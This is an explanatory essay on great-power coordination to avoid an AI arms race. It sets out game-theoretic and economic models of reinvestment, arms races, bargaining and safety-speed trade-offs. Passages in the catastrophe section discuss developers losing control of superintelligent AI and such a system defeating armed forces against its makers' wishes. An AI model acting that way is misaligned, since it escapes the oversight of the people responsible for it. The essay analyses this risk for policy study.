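# Great-power coordination to avoid an AI arms race, and the problem of strategic balance

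## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Great-power coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means agreement among the strongest states, above all the United States and China, on how fast they develop AI or what they build with it. The subject is part of arms control and international security, and most of its terms come from those fields.

The problem starts with how a single country uses its gains from AI. If AI raises national income or makes the armed forces more capable, the government can distribute the gain by spending it on consumption, public services, or transfers to citizens or other countries. It can also reinvest the gain in more AI, AI-enabled forces, or compute (the chips and data-centre capacity on which AI systems run). Most governments will do some of each, but the share they reinvest will depend partly on their rivals, because a rival that reinvests a larger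 share may eventually pull ahead.

The claim at issue is that states which expect an advantage from AI put its gains back into AI instead of distributing them, and that fear for the balance of power stops them from agreeing to do otherwise. It contains three assertions, any of which could be false while the others hold:

1. Governments expect AI to bring them a military or economic advantage over their rivals.
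2. This expectation, more than profit or ordinary economic planning, leads them to reinvest.
3. They fail to agree on restraint because each fears for the strategic balance, a division of power in which no state can expect to defeat or coerce its main rival.

Expecting an advantage does not by itself commit a government to reinvest. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a state might gain from spreading advanced AI through its economy without leading in its development. A government that believed this would have a strategic reason to train workers and equip hospitals, which looks much like distribution. Companies reinvest because they expect profit, and would do so even if their country had no rival. Talks can also fail for reasons other than fear, for instance because nobody has found a way to check compliance.

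### The security dilemma and relative gains

States that want only safety can still end up arming against each other, and the standard explanation comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each must protect itself, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that many of the steps a state takes for its own security make others less secure. This is the security dilemma. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a state has fewer purely defensive options. For example, a navy strong enough to protect its shipping can also raid another country's coast. The other country builds ships in reply, and both have spent money without becoming safer. AI raises the same difficulty. It could improve cyber defence, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,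 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls it a potent tool for undermining cyber defence as well, so a government that funds AI to protect its own networks gives its rival cause for worry.

Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors. Governments and opportunities change, so a bargain that both sides prefer today may not survive. Scholars call this the commitment problem.

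According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose by holding back while its rival does not. A state that could withstand that loss can wait to see what its rival does. Jervis names two other conditions that ease the dilemma: defence has the advantage over attack, and defensive postures look different from offensive ones. Katzke and Futerman judge that a similar distinction, between military and civilian uses, is almost impossible to make for general-purpose AI systems. Whether AI favours attack over defence is disputed.

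Relative gains are what a state gains compared with its rival, rather than in total. If an agreement adds 5 per cent to one country's income and 10 per cent to its rival's, both grow richer, but the first may still refuse because the second could turn the difference into military power. Jervis allows for this in a footnote, where he assumes that benefits to the other side will not make it better able to threaten the state later. The concern matters for distribution because money or technology sent abroad may strengthen a competitor, and money spent on pensions at home can't be spent on compute. Relative gains should matter less where neither state could use a lead to threaten the other.

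### Crisis stability and arms race stability

Strategic balance is the division of power between states. Strategic stability concerns their incentives. In its narrow sense, it means that no state has a reason to strike first (crisis stability) or to build up its forces (arms race stability). The Carnegie Endowment (2013) credits this definition to Edward Warner, a US representative at the New START nuclear arms talks, and notes that people who want to redefine the term have never agreed on a replacement. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, gives the same two conditions for nuclear-armed adversaries, while PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) describes the definition as one of the narrowest available. All three sources concern nuclear weapons. Applying the terms to AI extends them, so that arms race stability covers the build-up of AI and compute as well as warheads.

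Balance does not guarantee stability. If two states have equal forces but each could destroy the other's by firing first, both have a reason to fire early in a crisis. Some analysts worry that AI could create this situation by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of this might make states quick to fire. Arms race stability could suffer even without a crisis if each government sees the other's new data centres as an attempt to take the lead.

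### Two games, and what each asks of diplomats

Much of the disagreement over whether restraint is possible is about which of two games the rivals are playing. In both games, states A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does best of all by racing alone:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
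| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do, B reasons likewise, and they finish with 1 each instead of 10. Talking does not help, since each would gain by breaking its promise. Diplomats facing this game have to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing a lone racer more than the 2 points it gains by cheating. Repeating the game can also help. Jervis notes that racing is the only rational choice when the game is played once, but not when it repeats indefinitely. Repetition helps less if racing might bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others, because the loser may get no later round in which to retaliate.

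A trust dilemma differs in a single number. Racing alone now brings 2 instead of 12:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs come from Katzke and Futerman. They follow the same order of preferences as the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau that Jervis uses. Hunters who cooperate will catch a stag and all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Mutual restraint is every state's first choice, and it is stable because a state that expects its rival to hold back does worse by racing. Mutual racing is also stable, because no state wants to be the only one holding back. The diplomat's task is then assurance, which means convincing each state that its rival will hold back. Verification (the means of checking that others keep an agreement) works by raising each side's confidence,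 without changing the payoffs.

Suppose A assigns probability p to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better if p exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude from similar reasoning that verification could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect.

This conclusion depends heavily on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race together, compared with how much a state loses by racing when its rival would have held back. If the payoff for holding back alone is −100 instead of 0, to represent a state at its rival's mercy, the required confidence rises from 11 to about 93 per cent. Jervis has this case in mind when he says that a hunter who will starve without food today is likely to chase the rabbit, however much he trusts his companions. But if the payoff from a mutual race also falls,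 to −99, the required confidence returns to 11 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work, would be terrible for everyone in it. They argue that if ASI is powerful enough to be worth racing for, then racing risks an attack by a rival, a loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A government that doubts these dangers but fears its rival will see the same race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a model from the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), either situation can arise, depending largely on how bad states believe a loss of control would be.

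A less hopeful possibility is a deadlock game, in which both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint and negotiators have nothing to offer them. Each round of the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure, because two unsafe developers get 2 each and two safe ones get 1 each. Mutual safety becomes the better course overall only when the accumulated risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent. A government that thinks the danger is below its own threshold would therefore still prefer a mutual race.

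Analysts can also miss the cooperative outcome by leaving it out of their comparison. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and recommended building, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. Some warnings about AI have the same gap. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as warning that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That may well be right, but the warning does not cover a mutual moratorium.

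### The dispute over the term "arms race"

An AI arms race here means a competition in which states speed up AI development mainly because they fear a rival's progress. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. It found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, but accept that the competition could include a race in military applications.

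Their main reason is that AI is what economists call a general-purpose technology, an innovation with very broad uses, such as electricity or telecommunications. Unlike a missile, which has one use, an AI model may serve a bank, a hospital and an army, and better hospitals in one country do not make another's worse. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School, objects for this reason to treating AI as a zero-sum contest between nations.

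Private companies build most AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons, a contrast that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure, according to *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025), which calls this largely market-driven expansion an "arms race". The Bennett School essay regards that as a confusion, because observers attribute to countries what is close to a zero-sum fight for market share among the leading companies. Still, the line between company and state is blurred, since defence contractors have partnered with prominent AI companies to develop military applications.

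AI also "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Inspectors can count launchers, and a treaty can limit their number. AI capability has no agreed unit, and existing tests measure it imprecisely, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. The difficulty of measurement makes AI competition unlike a classic arms race, but it also gives a nervous government more room to assume the worst.

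Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that the two main rivals, the US and China, are racing at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear competition, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China. They also do not find China talking or behaving, at least in public, as though it meant to reach superintelligence first, though public conduct is weak evidence about a programme a state would want to hide. There is plenty of talk of racing in the US, including a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American policymakers invoke a race with China to argue for light regulation at home. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may start to race if the story becomes widely believed.

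None of this rules out an arms race in the sense given above, which depends on motive. States can compete out of fear over a technology that also has peaceful uses. But the civilian uses and private funding make the motive hard to establish, because a data centre built for profit looks much like one built out of fear.

### Which powers matter

The United States and China lead AI development, and both have nuclear weapons. Most formal work treats them as the only players. Roussel and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the computing infrastructure and talent ASI would require are immensely concentrated. Having only two players also keeps the mathematics manageable. But a two-player model leaves out others that matter. Russia has the nuclear forces to threaten any state whose AI programme it regards as a mortal danger, and Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The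 Bennett School essay argues that the race metaphor reduces policy for the so-called middle powers to choosing a side, when their security depends more on their place in global supply chains.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and each helps answer a different question. Formal models show which assumptions produce a race, but not whether governments hold those assumptions. Earlier arms control shows what rivals have agreed on with other technologies. Budgets and investment show what governments and companies do with their gains, but not why. Simulations record how people choose, and surveys record what they say they fear, usually with nothing at stake. The diplomatic record shows what the powers have been willing to sign.

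## Economic and bargaining models of why states reinvest

A government might reinvest much of its gains from AI even if it had no rival. Economists can estimate how much, and the estimate is a useful benchmark because fear of another state has to explain only the reinvestment above it.

### A state with no rival

In an AK model, named after the equation Y = AK, a country's income (Y) is proportional to its capital (K), which here means chips, data centres and trained AI systems. Each unit of income the country reinvests raises its yearly income by a fixed return, r, however much it has already invested. The government discounts the future at a rate ρ, its impatience. Its aversion to uneven consumption, θ, measures how strongly it objects to the country consuming much more in some years than in others.

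Under the government's best plan, consumption grows at the rate (r − ρ)/θ. Reinvesting a share s of income makes income grow at the rate sr. On a steady path the two rates are equal, which gives

s = (r − ρ)/(θr)

With ρ = 2 per cent and θ = 2, the government reinvests 40 per cent of its income when the return is 10 per cent. If AI raised the return to 50 per cent, the share would rise to only 48 per cent. Each unit saved would earn more, but the country would be so much richer later that it would have less reason to cut consumption now.

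The result depends heavily on θ. A government with θ = 1 would reinvest 80 per cent at the lower return and 96 per cent at the higher one, while one with θ = 3 would reinvest about 27 and 32 per cent. Nobody can observe a government's θ directly, so high reinvestment alone does not prove an arms race and may only mean that the government is patient.

Growth models normally treat military spending as a cost. In *The Economics of War*, Chakraborty (2026) uses an AK model in which the armed forces take a share of output and the country invests a fixed share of the remainder, so military spending slows growth. In a second version, defence research can raise productivity. With the paper's parameters, growth in this version rises from 1 per cent a year without military spending to about 1.4 per cent when the military takes 3 per cent of output, then falls to about 0.6 per cent when it takes 8 per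 cent. Chakraborty chose the parameters to produce a plausible hump-shaped curve and did not estimate them. The model also omits strategic responses by other countries.

Models that assume military spending adds nothing to future income do not fit AI well. The assumption holds for a tank, but to the extent that AI capital has both civilian and military uses, a state can strengthen its economy and its forces with one purchase. This makes an arms race less expensive.

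### Richardson's equations

The oldest mathematical account of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began work on it while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out his two equations, in which x and y are the arms of two countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

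The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries add to their arms. Each country arms faster when its rival has more arms (k and l) and slower when its own arms are already a heavy burden (a and b, which Richardson called fatigue). Standing grievances add a constant amount to each rate (g and h). The build-up settles at a fixed level if fatigue outweighs the reaction to the rival's arms (ab > kl). Otherwise it goes on without limit.

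For example, suppose both countries have fatigue of 0.4 and grievance of 1. If each reacts to the other with a strength of 0.2, both settle at 5 units of arms. At 0.3 they settle at 10. At 0.5 they never settle, and both stocks eventually grow by about 10 per cent a year. Disarmament does not last while the grievances remain, because two countries that scrapped all their arms would begin rebuilding at the rates g and h.

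AI could weaken the fatigue terms because AI that earns revenue can pay for its own expansion, while an army drains the budget. If fatigue in the example fell from 0.4 to 0.15, even the mild reaction of 0.2 would produce an endless build-up, though neither country had become more fearful. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. With fatigue of 0.4 and a reaction of 0.3 to each rival, two countries settle down, but adding a third raises each country's total reaction to 0.6, which exceeds its fatigue.

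Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They include no budget and no decision to go to war. He tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. Smith objects that purely internal causes, such as a military-industrial complex, can produce the same curve, and so can two countries that are both responding to a third. For the same reasons, rising AI investment in both the United States and China would not by itself show that the two countries are responding to each other. Later statistical evidence for Richardson's model is thin. Military spending in India and Pakistan appeared to fit it from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear.

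Smith also reports an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that the equations assume constant or declining returns, while newer military technologies may have increasing returns. If they do, the leader's dominance in its chosen technology grows, and weaker states have reason to look for a different weapon. There may also be two resting points, one high and one low, in which case arms control could move both countries from the high one to the low one.

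### Guns, butter and the threat of attack

In Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993), states choose how much to arm, whereas Richardson's states react without choosing. In every period, two states divide their resources between arms and the things they value for their own sake ("butter"), and decide whether to attack each other. Powell gives conditions under which neither attacks.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, restates the model in a form that is easy to follow. The two states' resources add up to 1 in each period. A war destroys a share d of them permanently. The winner takes over everything that survives and, having no enemy left, consumes all of it. The loser gets nothing. Each state compares this gamble with continued peace, in which it consumes whatever its army does not cost. When both states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war if

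d < m₁ + m₂ + (1 − d)Δp

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two arms budgets, and Δp is the advantage of attacking, meaning the difference between a state's chance of winning when it arms for war and strikes and its chance when its rival does so. Suppose that Δp is zero and that war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. If the two arms budgets together take 10 per cent, the condition for war does not hold. If competition pushes them to 25 per cent, at least one state would do better to fight once and stop paying for arms. Powell quotes a 1953 letter by President Eisenhower, who thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or dictatorship.

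In the peaceful equilibrium, each state arms just enough to leave its rival indifferent between peace and attack. Both states arm even though they care only about consumption and not about being ahead for its own sake, which is presumably why Powell calls the old dispute over absolute and relative gains "superfluous".

How much a state needs to arm depends on how fast its rival can build. In a separate model by the political scientist James Fearon, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least a certain multiple of the defender's arms. Patient states that place enough value on each other's territory keep building until neither could win by adding arms once more before the other responds. If the multiple is 1.5 and a state can add one unit before its rival notices, both stop at 3 units. If it can add five units unnoticed, neither is safe until both have more than 10. By the same reasoning,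 a state would need a larger reserve of compute if its rival could hide a large training run.

In these models, resources do not grow from one period to the next, so a state that spends less on arms can only consume more. The interesting case for AI is one where today's spending also determines how much each state will have in the future.

### How a gap compounds

In a hypothetical example, states A and B both start with a yearly income of 100, and every unit reinvested adds 0.5 to yearly income. A reinvests 40 per cent of its income and B reinvests 20 per cent, so A grows by 20 per cent a year and B by 10 per cent.

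| Return per unit | A reinvests | B reinvests | Years | A's income | B's income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 10 | 619 | 259 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 3 | 583 | 274 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 10 | 259 | 259 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 10 | 619 | 619 | 1.0 |

At the lower return, A needs eight years to become twice as rich as B. At a return of 2 per unit, it needs three. These differences in growth explain the fear that a state will fall behind if it distributes its gains from AI.

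If both hold to 20 per cent, the ratio stays at one and each consumes 80 in the first year instead of 60. But both also grow more slowly. By the fifth year, each would be consuming about 117, compared with about 124 if both had reinvested 40 per cent.

Whether restraint is worthwhile therefore depends on how much a state would reinvest without a rival. For the government with θ = 2, that level is 48 per cent at a return of 50 per cent, so a limit of 20 per cent would leave it worse off. Such a limit makes sense only if faster growth brings some harm that the example omits, such as a risk of catastrophe. But if fear has pushed both states to reinvest 70 per cent, an agreement to return to 48 per cent would keep the ratio at one and leave both better off by their own standards. Only the reinvestment above 48 per cent is waste due to rivalry, and an observer cannot tell how large it is from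 spending levels alone.

### Why the bargain is hard to keep

The threat of retaliation in later rounds is a weak safeguard, because cheating changes the players' relative strength before the next round begins. If A secretly reinvests 40 per cent for three years at a return of 2, it is more than twice as strong as B by the time B finds out. B can then match A's rate, but that only holds A's relative lead constant. To catch up, B would have to reinvest at a higher rate than A for years, and A would be able to see it doing so.

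Fearon (1995) gave the general form of this problem in *Rationalist explanations for war*. The paper argues that because fighting is costly, there should be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to it. Two things can prevent rational governments from reaching that settlement. One is private information about strength or resolve, which each side has reason to misrepresent. The other is the commitment problem, which operates even when both sides know everything about each other.

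Fearon models a rising state and a declining one that divide some benefit in every period. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts or goes to war. After the first period, the rising state becomes permanently more likely to win a war, so it will demand more, and no earlier promise will stop it. To keep the peace, it can at most give up the entire benefit in the first period. If the coming shift in power is large compared with the cost of war, even that is too little, and the declining state attacks while it is still relatively strong. According to Fearon, it acts less from fear of a future attack than from fear of the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

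Powell shows that the same condition underlies several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. In the example above, if a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two incomes, A's chance rises from 50 per cent to 68 per cent when its income reaches 583 against B's 274. If that shift happens in a single period and war destroys 10 per cent of everything, B can expect 45 per cent of the original total by fighting now (half of the surviving 90). Once A is stronger, it can secure 61 per cent by force, so it cannot credibly promise B more than 39 per cent, and B fights. If war destroyed 20 per cent, B could expect 40 per cent by fighting and A could credibly leave it up to 46 per cent, so a deal would be possible. A deal becomes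 possible when war would destroy more than about 15 per cent of the total.

The speed of a shift matters as much as its size. If the same 18-point shift came in nine steps of two points, Powell's condition would hold only if war destroyed less than about 2 per cent. This is a reason to slow a transition even when nobody can prevent it.

Promises to share the gains from AI run into the same limit. A leading state could offer its rival a fraction of its future AI income, but it would owe the payments during the years when it was becoming strong enough to stop them. Fearon suggests that the rising state could solve this problem by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. Great powers in classical European diplomacy did something similar through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Proposals for sharing AI have to address whether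 compute or model access could serve the same purpose.

German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power and could not have relied on a Russian promise not to exploit it in the Balkans. Yet they also seem to have hoped that Russia would give way, so Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it alone. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to the approach of superintelligence and puts more weight on commitment problems. Nuclear weapons are a difficulty for this extension, because when a war would destroy nearly everything, avoiding it leaves the two sides a very large surplus to bargain over.

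These results do not apply directly to reinvestment, because Fearon's preventive-war model takes the shift in power as given, whereas a state that reinvests in AI chooses it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) treats militarization as a decision that the rival learns about through signals, and examines whether the threat of ending cooperation after a revealed breach can keep the peace without militarization. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos 2018) is closer still to the case of AI. In its model, two sides contest part of their combined output and cannot sign binding contracts on arms. Both arm even when they settle peacefully, because the better-armed side gets a larger share of the settlement. A government may thus build AI capability it never expects to use in war, to strengthen its position in bargaining over trade or territory.

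### Testing the assumptions

The compounding example depends on its assumption of a fixed return. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, returns diminish, so each new unit of capital adds less than the one before. A state that reinvests twice as much as its rival then ends up richer by a fixed factor, instead of widening its lead for ever. If capital earns a third of income, a common textbook figure, the factor is about 1.4. If capital earns four-fifths, it is 16. The long-run advantage from reinvesting more therefore depends heavily on whether AI can replace labour so thoroughly that capital does most of the work. A state that expects this has much more reason to fear a rival's head start than one that regards AI as another useful machine.

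Metz and Viorel add diminishing returns to a version of Richardson's equations. In their model, each state's capital grows with its own investment but is reduced by the rival's level of security, and one side's gain in security is exactly the other's loss. This last assumption is strong because it rules out both states becoming safer together.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) describe how a national AI build-up might run into limits. As a country uses more AI, it runs short of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. The shortage prompts investment, and the new capacity leads to more use and another shortage. This loop drives reinvestment even without a rival. They expect growth to follow an S-shape, fast at first and then flat as inputs run short, though foreign suppliers could delay the plateau. Some inputs also take longer to add than others, so a country with plenty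 of chips may have to wait for the power to run them. They argue that an arms race might follow if governments start to base decisions on their adversary's relative AI power. Each side might then try to damage the other's inputs as well as expand its own. The model is a causal diagram with no simulation behind it, and it assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power.

States also need time to turn wealth into military force. Smith points out that military expenditure is an input, and that countries differ in how much capability they get for the same money. Clancy and Naugle measure national power in AI partly by total computing capacity, but an army with more compute still has to build drones, train crews and rewrite its doctrine. In the example, a five-year delay would give the slower state five years of warning and make a bargain easier to sustain by spreading the shift over more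 periods, though it would not shrink the eventual gap. These benefits disappear if AI can quickly increase military force without new hardware, as it might in cyber operations.

Ideas leak and researchers move, so one country's reinvestment can also benefit its rival. Clancy and Naugle allow for a country that builds on foreign models. Suppose that a quarter of what A reinvests also earns the same return for B, at no cost to B. In the first case in the table, the ratio of A's income to B's would then rise towards two to one but never exceed it, because B has more to copy as A pulls ahead and so grows faster. Spillovers on this scale would weaken the strategic reason to outspend a rival, since part of the money would strengthen the rival. They would also give the leader a reason for secrecy and export controls, which a government might use to limit spillovers if it wanted to keep the race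 going.

All of these models treat the state as a single decision-maker, so they leave out the people within it who might want the money. Powell's paper includes a variant with two domestic factions, in which the one in power must give the other a minimum share of national resources to prevent a coup or civil war. Voters could impose a similar minimum. If they insisted on receiving 70 per cent of the gains from AI, the government could reinvest at most 30 per cent unless it borrowed, however much it feared its rival. If such a minimum constrained only one of the two rivals, the gap between them would widen, and leaders might cite this when they ask voters for patience. Powell also cites work by the economists Besley and Coate on why elected leaders pass up investments that would benefit the country. One reason is that the investment would lower their chances of staying in office, and a leader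 who expected AI to put many supporters out of work might hesitate for the same reason.

Class interests may also matter. According to *Both guns and butter, or neither*, an unsigned Wikisum summary of a 2003 article, Narizny argues that rearmament tends to require progressive taxes and state intervention, both of which hurt the upper classes most. Conservative governments facing a sudden threat would therefore be more willing than left-wing ones to rely on alliances or appeasement. AI may be different because private investors pay for much of the build-up and expect to profit from it.

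The type of regime could also change the outcome. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (Fearon, 2013) presents a model in which citizens of a democracy extend their own rights to the people of any territory they take over. In the model, democracies do not fight one another, but pairs with at least one autocracy sometimes do, when fighting is cheaper than deterrence. The United States and China would be such a pair.

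Rivalry can even force rulers to share output with their subjects. *Butter and Guns* (Grossman and Mendoza, 2001) models rulers who compete for land by war and for subjects by pay. Because subjects can change their allegiance, every ruler has to pay them the full value that one more producer would add to output. Few citizens of a modern great power can move to its rival so easily, but leading AI researchers can, and competition between states already seems to bring them higher pay more than sacrifice. The effect would fade if AI systems took over the work that rulers now need people to do.

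## Game models of a race that could end in catastrophe

The models described so far treat one state's build-up as a danger only to its rival. Advanced AI may also endanger the state that builds it, and everyone else, if its developers lose control of it. A state that takes more care to avoid mistakes is more likely to lose the race, and it may still suffer from the winner's mistakes.

### Trading safety for speed

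*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

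A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader sets its safety at 0.3 and the race ends in disaster 70 per cent of the time. Halving the enmity cuts that to 40 per cent.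 Two equally capable teams with any enmity at all take no precautions.

The formulas in the paper give the overall risk of disaster before anyone knows how large the lead will be. These are the results for µ = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

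Less enmity makes the race safer, and fewer teams usually do too. A higher µ also makes it safer, because large differences in capability become more likely and teams gain less from cutting corners. Surprisingly, knowing more about capability makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, must choose one level of safety for all circumstances. In this example with two teams, cutting corners does not raise the chance of winning enough to justify the risk. When both teams can see the gap in capability, three-quarters of races are close enough that a leader with full enmity reduces its precautions.

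Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals might therefore keep their progress secret, but add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Inspections to check compliance would raise the same difficulty, since they might reveal that the race was close.

The result is weaker if luck also plays a part. In the original model, the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) assumes instead that better performance raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Information then has two opposing effects, because rivals compete harder when they learn that they are close and compete less when they learn that they are far apart. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. The paper also drops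 the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The risk grows as the loser's precautions matter more, partly because laggards take fewer precautions and partly because each side can rely on the other's.

### When the danger outweighs the prize

Enmity in the 2013 model has a maximum of 1, so losing the race is never worse than disaster. Even a state that regards the two as equally bad may have reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman address those who want the United States to race because ASI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. They accept this premise for the sake of argument, assume that states are well informed and care most about survival, and ask what else follows.

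A rival that shared these beliefs would see an American ASI project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. A rival would refrain if it had not grasped the importance of ASI, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. It would also refrain if it did not know how far the project had got, but a project that needs enormous data centres would be hard to hide. Or it might refrain because it expected to win the race itself, but the race must then be very close, which leaves neither side time to spend on safety.

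Winning the race would also be dangerous. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also do so against its makers' wishes. To give a decisive advantage, it would probably have to improve very suddenly, leaving its makers little time to adapt their methods of control. Even if they kept control, the few people commanding the system could dominate their own country, and an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

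The argument works only if these dangers are large, as an example in the same paper shows. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build ASI if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Restraint would be the better choice only if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10 per cent, so the United States would need 90 per cent confidence in Chinese compliance. If the risks of war and of tyranny at home raised the total danger of building to 40 per cent, 60 per cent confidence would be enough. The claim that verification could be far from perfect holds only in cases like the second one.

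The argument is also weaker against a government that expects AI to bring a gradual advantage. Such a government need not fear a sudden loss of control, and its rival has less reason to attack.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a single inequality to determine which of the two dilemmas applies. In their model, two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

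Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a trust dilemma, which the paper calls a coordination game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is 10 and a trust dilemma when c is 20. A mutual race is stable in both cases, because a country whose rival has accelerated loses c whether or not it accelerates too.

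### Income earned along the way

AI brings in money long before it reaches AGI, and Abraham and colleagues add this income to a version of the game with many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and both countries then collect an interim return on their investment. If each country fixes its pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R − F

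Here R is what each country earns per round when both hold back, and F is what a country earns per round by accelerating alone. Let p be 0.9. With the cost of 10 that produced a prisoner's dilemma, the left side is about 0.67, so restraint is stable if a country earns at least 0.67 more per round when both hold back than it would by accelerating alone. With the cost of 20, the left side is about −0.44, so restraint fails if a country earns over 0.44 more per round by accelerating alone, even though both governments fear catastrophe enough to prefer holding back. When AGI is further away, smaller differences in income are enough to change the outcome.

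The paper does not estimate whether racing or restraint earns more. Racing probably does, because a company that releases a stronger model sooner will usually earn more in the meantime. Restraint might earn more if haste led to accidents and a public backlash, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues raise among the limits of their model.

Countries can also make their restraint conditional. Suppose each will accelerate permanently as soon as it sees the other do so, so a country that cheats is alone in front for only one round. With a cost of 10 and p at 0.9, restraint holds even if the payoff from accelerating alone is 9 higher per round, as long as a mutual race has no higher payoff than mutual restraint. This is much more encouraging than the fixed-pace result, but the model leaves out the lasting lead a cheating country could gain by reinvesting.

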